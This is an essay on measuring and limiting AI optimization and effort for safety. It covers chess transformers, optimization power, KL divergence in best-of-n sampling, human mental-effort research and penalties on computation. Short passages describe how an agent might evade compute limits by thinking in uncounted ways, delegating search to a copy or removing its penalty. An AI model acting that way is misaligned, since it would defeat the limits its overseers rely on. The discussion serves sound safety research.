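In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, which chooses moves without search, to copy Stockfish's preferred moves in ordinary chess. They then tested it on two variants outside its training. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network's moves were legal 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96% in Horde.

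The quality of its play declined more. In tournaments against five weakened chess engines, the network came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. On Lichess, its ratings were 1550 in ordinary chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that switching to Chess960 hurt the network less on Lichess than against engines because its human opponents also rely on memorized openings, while an engine searches for the best move in either game.

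These results support the view that a searchless agent becomes less capable outside its training, but that doesn't necessarily make it milder. In Horde, the network kept making legal moves that lost games. An AI that paints cars might likewise keep fluently carrying out its learned plans in an unfamiliar situation where they do damage. Its own actions may also lead it into such situations. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network trained on games played with search reaches different positions when it plays without search, because its own play is weaker.

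The opposing view is that a limit on compute per decision restricts almost nothing, because optimization can be stored in the weights. *Chessformer*'s network plays strong chess with 7.6 billion FLOPs per move, about a twenty-thousandth of what the heating agent uses for one answer. Jones's exchange rate suggests that a developer can make up for much of a strict limit per move by training longer. If the network stays the same size, longer training doesn't increase the compute per decision, so a limit of 10¹⁴ FLOPs per response applies equally to a barely trained model and a thoroughly trained one.

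Such a limit still has some effect, since switching off the search lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points and the 2026 chess program's by 1,593. Whether the limit is enough depends on what the network can do without search, because an agent that already learned a harmful plan in training doesn't need to search for it.

A network may also still search internally when it runs without an explicit search. Millidge thinks, though he is unsure, that powerful search is hard to fit into one pass of a current network, because the pass has a fixed length and doesn't branch. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others that found evidence of learned planning in one of Leela's networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined the same network and found that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) encouraged look-ahead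 by training a model to predict future moves as well as the next one. That model's rating was 653 points higher than that of a model trained to predict only the next move.

Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization, with most of it amortized. A language model that reasons in writing already does this to some extent, because it draws ideas from its weights and compares them in its written steps. A token limit restricts how much the model can compare, but it can still produce any plan that its weights give it immediately.

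## Effort spent and optimization achieved

The measures so far all concern the computation behind a decision. Optimization power measures the result instead. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them by how much the agent wants them. If the agent achieves outcome x, its optimization power in bits is

$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as } x}.$$

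An agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has achieved log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

Suppose a radiator controller has 1,024 temperature settings and has to find the cheapest one that keeps the rooms warm. The optimization power is 10 bits however the controller finds it, but the number of tests can vary. If the settings are in random order, the controller may have to simulate the house at all 1,024. If they run from coolest to hottest, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat, which takes 10 tests. If the answer is already in memory, it needs no tests.

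Yudkowsky deliberately distinguished optimization achieved from effort spent. A reader suggested that finding the highest of many hills should count for more than climbing the only hill, even if both peaks are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was an attempt to measure effort, which depends on who is searching, since one kind of search can get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

### Objections to counting bits

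The number of bits depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If the manufacturer extends the controller's dial to 1,048,576 settings, and all the new ones would overheat the house, the same choice is now worth 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) avoids this by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimization power is then log₂(1/P), where P is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Adding settings that would never be used by default doesn't change this measure. If the old thermostat would have chosen the best setting half the time, choosing it is worth only 1 bit.

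But someone has to supply the default. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that this is "the entire problem", because anyone who knows that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley already knows which tasks are hard. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests comparing an agent with a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. This makes the choice of default explicit, but we still have to decide which part of the world to replace with the reference agent, so the problem of attribution remains.

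We also need to know what the agent wants. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes attributing preferences to a mind only when doing so shortens our description of what happens. Specifying the desired sequence takes about 30 bits, so attributing that preference doesn't shorten the description.

A third objection is that many bits may bring little benefit. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's and only slightly better. One reply is that this comes from the problem being solved, not from a flaw in the measure. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That is a reason to consider the measure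 consistent, but an operator who wants to know how much an agent has changed the world still learns little from the hundred bits.

Another reader compared two problems with equally rare solutions. The first is to find what to add to one given number to get another. The second is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If each has one solution among 2⁴⁰ candidates, solving either counts as 40 bits of optimization. The first takes one subtraction, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of the second kind. A pocket calculator therefore scores as well as a program that could break the 40-bit hash in the heating-up game. This is a decisive objection to using optimization power to measure effort or sophistication, though Yudkowsky didn't intend it for that purpose.

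Readers also disagreed about exhaustive search, which gets the maximum score if it has unlimited time. The defenders answered that an AI facing destruction in a year would score zero if its search took longer. This answer holds only if the score applies to the whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to the algorithm, which has no definite optimization power by itself.

### Counting how much better the outcome is

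A preference ordering over outcomes can't always compare gambles. Suppose one agent gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability, while another gets the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. To compare these gambles, we need to know how much better each outcome is than the next, so we have to give each one a utility.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of utility. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst one, then calculates how much of the default expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one accounts for half the total, so achieving it is worth 1 bit instead of 2. Adding an outcome worth minus a million changes this result even if that outcome never happens. The post says such additions can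 make optimization power arbitrarily low, but its definition gives almost exactly 2 bits here, because the original four outcomes are almost equally good relative to the new worst one, so the measure is again close to counting outcomes.

There is a general obstacle to such measures. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a measure should stay the same if we add a constant to all of them or double them. It should also vary smoothly, be zero when the agent leaves expected utility unchanged, and be higher whenever expected utility is higher. Suppose we also want the value of a gamble to be the average of the values of its outcomes. Any such average that ranks all gambles as expected utility does must be the utility function itself with a different zero and unit. The measure is therefore

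$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{default}}[U]}{c},$$

where the scale c can depend only on the default and the utilities. Apart from the choice of c, it tells us nothing beyond the gain in expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant, who devised Cartesian frames, suggested dropping the averaging. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce at least as good a result. If the heating agent rebuilds half the house to save no more money than turning one dial would have, it gets credit only for turning the dial.

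### Paying to depart from a default

Garrabrant's proposal needs a way to measure disturbance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same D(p‖q) that appears in the formula for mismatch cost. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use it as the price of making a decision. They start with an agent that would choose option x with probability p₀(x) by default, and assume three things about the cost of narrowing its options:

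1. The cost depends only on how probable the remaining options were.
2. Narrowing the options in two stages costs the same as doing it at once.
3. Narrowing them to something less probable costs more.

Only a logarithm fits all three. For example, going from 1,024 equally likely settings to 32 costs 5 bits, going from 32 to 1 costs another 5, and going directly from 1,024 to 1 costs 10. If U(x) is the utility of option x, the agent's best choice probabilities p are those that achieve

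$$\max_p \Big( \mathbb{E}_p[U] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, D(p \,\|\, p_0) \Big).$$

The first term is the expected utility, and D(p‖p₀) is the divergence from the default, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The parameter β sets the exchange rate, so that each nat costs 1/β units of utility. The solution is

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}.$$

When β is zero, the agent follows its default. As β grows, it chooses the best option more often. Suppose the best of the 1,024 settings has utility 1, the others have utility 0 and the default is to pick at random. At β = 6.93, the agent chooses the best setting half the time, which is a divergence of 4 bits from the default. Always choosing it would take 10 bits, and at this β the penalty for those bits would almost exactly equal the utility gained.

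A limit on divergence restricts how far an agent's behaviour can move from its default. If the default probability of an action is one in a million, making that action certain requires a divergence of at least about 20 bits. But divergence depends only on the probabilities before and after the decision, so limiting it doesn't limit the number of steps the agent takes to decide. A controller that tests settings at random, with repeats allowed, needs about 710 tests for an even chance of finding the best one. Those tests move its behaviour by 4 bits, while the 10 tests on the ordered dial move it by 10 bits.

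Ortega and Braun do connect β to work in one case, where an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number it draws. They show that β plays a similar role to the number of draws. Their theorem guarantees a close match only when there are so many draws that the agent almost always finds the highest number in the urn. They leave the link with running time and memory to future research.

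The agent also does not have to calculate the trade-off itself, which would be a harder problem than the original decision. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that an agent whose planning stops early may only appear to an outside observer to be weighing utility against information. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes sampling methods that reproduce the formula's probabilities exactly without an exhaustive search. The same final behaviour, and so the same divergence, can therefore come from very different amounts of computing.

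### The best of n answers

Developers of language models use this divergence routinely. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures the "degree of optimization" by the divergence from the original model:

$$D_n = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} \text{ nats}.$$

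This follows from ranking each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. The best of n answers ranks below u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the likelihood of an answer of rank u by n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

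For 1,024 answers, the divergence is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. Doubling the number of answers doubles the work of writing them but adds only about one bit to the divergence. Average optimization power, by the reward model's ranking, is about 10.8 bits, so the two measures of the result differ from each other as well as from effort.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives another bound that is much lower when the chosen answers were already likely. Suppose the heating agent can answer only "heat pump" or "gas boiler", with equal probability, and the reward model scores "heat pump" higher. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers makes "heat pump" practically certain, so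 the divergence is only 1 bit.

| Method | Tests or answers | Divergence | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 settings in turn | 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Halving the ordered dial | 10 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Stored setting | 0 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Random settings, with repeats | 710 | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Best of 1,024 varied answers | 1,024 | 8.6 bits | 10.8 bits |
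| Best of 1,024, only two possible answers | 1,024 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) nevertheless use "optimization effort" for a divergence budget in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on the judgments of a much larger one, which stood in for people's true preferences. Beyond a certain budget, optimizing for a small model's score can stop improving the larger model's score or even lower it. Their formula, which combines the budget with the amount of training data, fits their results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). So the divergence helps predict when optimization goes wrong, even though it doesn't measure the work done.

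Divergence from the default is less reliable for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve answers and to over-optimize them, and concluded that divergence is inadequate for comparing how much two methods optimize. It also found that penalizing divergence during training brought no measurable improvement in the true score at a given divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more favorable account of the penalty, but notes that a larger one may mean more training steps, and therefore more work, to reach the same divergence.

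### Which one should a limit target?

An operator can enforce a limit on effort by counting FLOPs or samples, without knowing the agent's goal or what would have happened without the agent. Such a limit also makes it harder for the agent to search for strange plans, and it sometimes gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on the optimization achieved. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing some dangerous answer, taking the best of 1,024 samples can raise that chance to at most about 0.1%, however highly the reward model scores the answer. Another method with the same KL divergence from the original model, 8.6 bits, could raise it to almost 50%.

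That guarantee depends on drawing every answer from the original model. An agent that already has an extreme plan stored in its weights can carry it out with very little effort, and an agent that has a copy do the searching may use little effort itself. A limit on the result covers both cases because it applies to what the agent does, wherever the plan came from.

To make an AI mild, the main limit should therefore be on the result, with a limit on effort as a second safeguard. But optimization power is the wrong measure of the result to limit. If an AI's score depends only on whether at least one car is pink, a world with one pink car and a world with a million both get the top score, so they count as the same number of bits of optimization power. Measuring departure from a default can distinguish them, provided the default rarely leads to a million pink cars. The constrained agent in *Consequentialist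 Objectives and Catastrophe* is similar, since its constraint keeps its choice of policy close to a starting distribution.

The choice of what to compare with the default also matters. Developers can calculate how likely a language model was to write a particular text before and after training, but a small change in the text can have large effects. Adding three zeros to an order for heat pumps might add only a few bits to the measured departure from the default. A limit on departures in the world would catch this, but it would require reliably predicting the order's effects.

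## How mental effort is measured in humans

Nobody can count the FLOPs or samples a person uses, as an operator can for an AI. Psychologists have long measured mental effort in other ways. They ask people how hard they are working, record bodily signs, offer choices between tasks, or add a second task and see how much performance suffers. *Cognitive effort* (Westbrook and Braver, 2015) points out that nobody has proposed a single working definition of mental effort that unifies this research.

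### Ratings and pupils

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own effort and frustration, and how well they did.

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used it with the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person decides whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back, if the letters are K, R, K, the third is a match. The table gives averages for 25 young adults. Ratings run from 0 to 21, and d′ measures how well participants told matches from non-matches, with 0 meaning they did no better than guessing.

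| N | Mental demand | Effort | Time per correct answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 592 ms | 3.42 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 714 ms | 2.84 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 734 ms | 2.26 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 713 ms | 1.65 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 687 ms | 1.53 |
| 6 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 640 ms | 1.08 |

The mental demand rating kept rising up to the 6-back, but the effort rating stopped rising at about the 4-back. Participants also gave correct answers faster in the 6-back than in the 2-back. Perhaps some of them stopped tracking the letters and guessed, and so worked less on a harder task.

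Pupils follow a similar pattern. In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty read people strings of three to seven digits, one per second, and photographed their eyes. The pupils widened with each new digit and narrowed again as the person repeated the string. Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) tested 22 students with strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits. Their pupils widened until they reached the limit of their memory, stayed about the same size, and then shrank once there were too many digits to hold. A medium-sized pupil can therefore mean either a moderate load or an overload.

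### What people will give up to avoid thinking

Researchers can use people's choices to measure mental effort without asking them to describe it. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), 43 people chose between two decks of cards on each of 500 trials. The chosen card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, the person said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour changed from the previous trial 10% of the time in one deck and 90% of the time in the other, so the second deck required much more switching between tasks. Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

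Kool and colleagues told participants that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so choosing the easier deck would not let them finish sooner. The 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time, so wanting to make fewer mistakes doesn't seem to fully explain the preference either. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found a similar preference in 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time.

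Westbrook and colleagues used money to measure how strongly people want to avoid a task, which deck choices don't show. They offered participants $2 to repeat a harder level of the N-back or $1 to repeat the 1-back. After each choice they raised or lowered the smaller offer, halving the adjustment each time, and after six choices it was close to the amount at which the person had no preference. On average, the young adults found $2 for the 4-back about as attractive as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. A group of 25 adults aged 63 to 88 would give up $1.60. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, not for accuracy, and harder levels were still worth less to them after the analysis adjusted for their errors and response times.

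Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, used pain instead of money. Each of 39 volunteers made 50 choices between 20 seconds of the N-back and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. The researchers adjusted the heat for each person so that the five levels ranged from 10 to 80 on a scale where 100 meant extremely intense pain. When the alternative was the 4-back, participants chose the strongest heat about 28% of the time.

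The choices were most consistent with the task's unpleasantness growing with the square of N, which would make the 4-back four times as unpleasant as the 2-back. In Westbrook and colleagues' experiment, the money value of an offer fell roughly in a straight line as N rose. Vogel and colleagues suggest that how much people dislike effort may depend on what they are trading it against. Their scale also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that pain levels are equally spaced and that each step in N adds the same difficulty.

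### Adding a second task or a deadline

A fourth method measures how much capacity a task leaves over for a second task. In the 1970s Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people judge whether sentences such as "A follows B" correctly described a pair of letters while repeating a string of digits aloud. People took longer to judge the sentences when they had more digits to repeat, but in a later version with up to eight digits their error rate stayed at around 5%. The slowdown suggests that the tasks share some capacity, and the steady error rate suggests that they don't share all of it. If the second task used different capacity from the first, this method would miss much of the first task's effort.

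Time pressure works similarly. Before offering any heat, Vogel and colleagues had each person do 15 rounds of the 2-back and changed the gap between letters until the person scored between 0.75 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap could range from 19 milliseconds to 2.6 seconds. Someone who needs a longer gap to reach the same score presumably finds the task harder, but may just be slower at reading letters or pressing buttons.

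### Do the measures agree?

The measures agree fairly well when the same person moves from an easy task to a moderately hard one. As the task goes from 1-back to 4-back, people rate it as more effortful, perform less accurately and want more money to do it. The measures agree less well when a task becomes too hard or when researchers compare different people.

Westbrook and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys hard thinking in daily life. People who gave up less money to avoid the harder levels tended to score higher, though this explained only about 10% of the variation. When the analysis included both the money given up and the NASA-TLX ratings, the ratings did not reliably predict the score. In *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making*, women with anorexia rated the N-back as more frustrating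 than other women did and found the 4-back particularly demanding. But the study found no difference between the groups in how much money they would give up to avoid the harder levels.

Choices can also reveal a preference that people can't report. Even after being told that the decks differed in how often they switched tasks, twelve of Kool and colleagues' participants said they had never noticed, yet they had chosen the easier deck 71% of the time. But choices reflect more than difficulty. In the sample of 811, people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), although one might expect them to find it easier. They may have been quicker to notice which option was which. *Is it cognitive effort you measure* mentions some evidence that people who detect the difference avoid the harder option more.

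The variation in price between people matters most for measuring an embedded agent's computation. Some of Westbrook and colleagues' participants always chose the harder level, while others always chose the easier one. The 4-back requires everyone to keep track of the same four letters, so these prices can hardly measure the number of steps involved.

### Why energy doesn't settle it

Energy is a common unit for people and machines, but it is a poor measure of human mental effort. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Most of that supports activity that continues whatever the person is doing, and a demanding task usually changes the total by only a few percent. A 5% increase would add 3,600 joules over an hour, which is less than one food calorie. Google's median Gemini prompt used as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds, and that figure would be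 almost the same whether the person was doing algebra or daydreaming.

One influential theory was that mental effort uses up glucose, the brain's main fuel. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that self-control lowered people's blood glucose and that a sugary drink restored their performance. The theory is hard to believe because mental effort changes the brain's energy use only slightly. In some later experiments, people also did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink and spitting it out, which suggests that the sugar affected their motivation rather than their fuel supply.

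Ego depletion, the effect that glucose was supposed to explain, is also in doubt. The claim is that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had just used self-control would do worse than one who hadn't about 67% of the time. They then coordinated a replication with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, and in 2016 they reported an effect of 0.04. Baumeister objected that the first task in that study was a poor test of self-control. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues, using two other procedures with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, found an effect of 0.06, which would lower the 67% to about 52%.

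Those experiments used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about a full day of hard thinking. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had two groups work for more than six hours, one on hard versions and the other on easy versions of the same kinds of task. They used brain scans to track glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. By the end, glutamate had built up more in the hard group's lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling attention. That group had also shifted towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort. The researchers proposed that control becomes harder to exert because the brain has to keep glutamate from accumulating.

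The result came from a few dozen people, and nobody changed their glutamate levels to see whether their choices would change too. Glutamate is also involved in ordinary metabolism, and this kind of scan can't easily separate that from its role in signalling. Even if the explanation is right, glutamate would measure the strain on one region, not the amount of computation in the whole brain.

### Effort as a price

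In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the brain decides how much control to use by weighing its benefits against its cost. They define the expected value of control as

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state}) \cdot \text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal}).$$

The signal specifies what to concentrate on and how hard, and the state is the person's current situation. Suppose someone can earn $2 for a correct answer. Light concentration gives a 60% chance of success and costs the equivalent of $0.10, while full concentration gives a 90% chance and costs $0.80. After subtracting these costs, the expected values are $1.10 for light concentration and $1.00 for full concentration, so light concentration is better. If the prize rises to $5, the expected values become $2.90 and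 $3.70, so full concentration is better. This fits Kool and colleagues' finding that incentives affect how much people avoid demanding tasks.

The formula doesn't explain why concentrating has a cost. Vogel and colleagues describe two leading explanations, that the cost comes from limits on what the mind can compute, or that it is an opportunity cost. In 2013, Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues proposed an opportunity-cost account in which the feeling of effort reflects the value of the next-best thing a person could be doing with the same mental processes. On their account, homework should feel harder when a phone is within reach, even if the exercises are the same.

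On this account, felt effort depends on what else the same mental resources could be used for, not on how much computation a task takes. Recognizing a friend in a crowd takes a great deal of processing but feels effortless, perhaps because there is no better use for the visual system at that moment. Multiplying 47 by 38 in your head takes only a few steps, but it ties up working memory that you could use for almost any other task.

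The account based on computational limits explains why working memory and attention are so limited even though the brain has billions of cells working at once. Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues argue that two tasks interfere when they rely on the same internal representations. For example, naming the ink colour is hard when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because reading and colour naming both lead to a spoken word. The brain could avoid this interference by keeping separate representations for each task, but sharing them makes new tasks faster to learn. Control is then needed to hold one task back while another runs. This account fits well with the opportunity-cost account, since doing one task has an opportunity cost only if it stops the person from doing others.

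The opportunity-cost account has trouble explaining Kool and colleagues' experiment. Participants expected to spend the same hour in the same room whichever deck they chose, with nothing else to do, and they still avoided the harder deck. A defender of the account could say that the easier deck left more room for daydreaming, but this is difficult to test.

### What this suggests for artificial agents

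An AI's operator could also set a price for computing according to what else the hardware could be doing. Suppose the heating agent shares its chip with other agents. Another minute of thinking would delay 39 of them at six in the evening, but none at three in the morning, when the chip is otherwise idle. If the agent had to pay a price that rose and fell with this demand, it would stop thinking in the evening once more time on the chip was worth less to it than to the others. The operator could set this price without a decoding map or any knowledge of what the agent was thinking about.

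Such a price would help divide up computing, but it would do much less to keep an agent mild. It would be close to zero at three in the morning, when demand is low, even if the agent was searching for extreme plans. A person has only one brain, so concentrating on one thing always displaces something else, but an AI can avoid this by moving to another server.

Practice causes a different problem for inferring optimization from effort. An experienced driver can hold a conversation and still drive better than a learner who is concentrating hard, because practice has stored much of the optimization in advance, as training does for a neural network. Felt effort therefore fails the relevance test when we compare a person before and after practice, since it goes down as performance goes up. Westbrook and colleagues had participants practise every level of the N-back before they put a price on doing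 it, partly so that their performance would stabilize. An operator comparing an AI's effort over time would likewise need to know whether its training had changed between measurements.

### Human response times and model tokens

In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how long people take on a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model writes before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because processing time depends more on a model's hardware than on its effort. Of the seven kinds of problem they used, arithmetic was the quickest and ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, was the slowest. An earlier version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of problem.

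Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the model DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind. It was 0.97 when comparing the averages for different kinds, but that figure is based on only seven points.

Critics soon questioned what the match means. One objection, reported by Hu and Wang, is that models write long passages even about 2 + 2, so the length may be a habit from training. Another is that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. A third is that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similar pattern of effort, not a shared algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which made the same comparison for dilemmas in content moderation, also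 warns that correlations can't establish a shared algorithm.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort settings. The match with human times was almost the same at each setting, but so was the number of tokens, so this was a weak test. Their arithmetic results are better evidence against the habit explanation. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder problems, such as sums without and with carrying, the models wrote more tokens for the harder ones. Hu and Wang also cite a study of distilled models, which had learned to imitate another model's written reasoning. The distilled models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

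A problem can also take longer just because there is more to read. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, adjusted for this in a study of 120 people and 160 very short stories. Participants read the beginning and end of a story and chose which of two explanations fit better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The right answer is that his phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur argues that such items contain no formal clue to their difficulty that a model could have learned to recognize.

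After the adjustment, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so token counts explained about 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in human times. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning training produces the correlation with human times. Averaging many runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People got 82.5% right on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% right on items it got wrong.

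These studies support using token counts to rank problems by how much work they take a given model. They don't show that tokens measure human effort, because they compare tokens with response time, which isn't a measure of effort either. In the N-back, people answered faster at the hardest level than at the 2-back, although a limit of 1.5 seconds per letter may have contributed to this. The correlations also can't be used to convert the engineer's ten minutes into a number of tokens, since token counts from GPT-OSS-20B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B both correlate with human times. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s vary too widely to provide a conversion.

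## What happens when the measured quantity is penalized

An agent has no reason to change its token count if an operator only records it. But if the operator subtracts the count from the agent's reward, the agent can get more reward by thinking less, or by thinking in ways that aren't counted. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* studies this choice with a simple model of an agent that is penalized for each plan it considers.

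### When to stop looking for a better plan

Kinniment compares the agent to someone playing a slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets at a price of c each, but can cash in only the best one. Each ticket represents a plan, and its number is the plan's value.

Suppose the best plan so far has value v. Another draw beats it with probability 1 − v, and the average improvement is then (1 − v)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − v)²/2, and the agent should stop once this is no more than the price:

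$$\frac{(1-v)^2}{2} \le c, \quad\text{or}\quad v \ge 1 - \sqrt{2c}.$$

The agent only needs to look one draw ahead. The best value found so far never falls, so if the next draw's expected improvement is smaller than the penalty for drawing, the same will be true of every later draw.

With a penalty of c = 0.02 per draw, the agent stops at the first plan worth at least 0.8. One plan in five is that good, so the search takes 5 draws on average. At c = 0.0002, it stops at 0.98 after an average of 50 draws. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller makes the search only ten times longer. If the penalty is more than 0.5 per draw, the agent doesn't search at all.

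The agent still maximizes its total reward, but it acts as a satisficer over plans, accepting the first one that is good enough. Its final plan is equally likely to be any of those above the threshold, so at c = 0.02 it is a random choice from the best 20%. This resembles Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Arbital describes as aiming for a random outcome from, say, the top 1%. A quantilizer has this rule built in, while Kinniment's agent stops because further search would lower its total reward. She suggests that it might therefore have no reason to replace its way of deciding, but it would still gain by removing the penalty.

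Penalizing computation can also lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent that has a fixed period to solve increasingly hard puzzles and can go back to check its answers. Once it is confident enough in them, the penalty for further checking outweighs the likely gain, so its best option may be to shut down. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, its best option may be to give up immediately.

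### What the model assumes about measurement

The model assumes a perfect meter. Suppose the meter misses three draws in four at random. The average penalty then falls from 0.02 to 0.005 per draw, so the agent stops at 0.9 after about 10 draws. The search only doubles in length, even though the average penalty is four times too small. Random errors that average zero have no effect, because the agent maximizes its expected reward.

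The model also penalizes only the computation used to choose a plan, although a penalty based on a real meter would probably cover carrying it out too. Suppose the heating agent has found one plan worth 0.95 that would incur a penalty of 0.3 when carried out, and another worth 0.85 that would incur 0.05. The agent chooses the first if only search is penalized, but the second if all computation is, because the plans are then worth 0.65 and 0.80. An operator who raises the penalty to reduce searching therefore also changes which plans the agent prefers. The agent won't necessarily prefer milder plans, since ordering a thousand heat pumps takes about as much computation as ordering one.

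Kinniment suggests designing systems so that all plans take similar amounts of computation to carry out. The penalty then lowers every plan's value equally, and the agent still stops at 0.8. But if the penalty for carrying out a plan is above 0.8, doing nothing becomes the best option.

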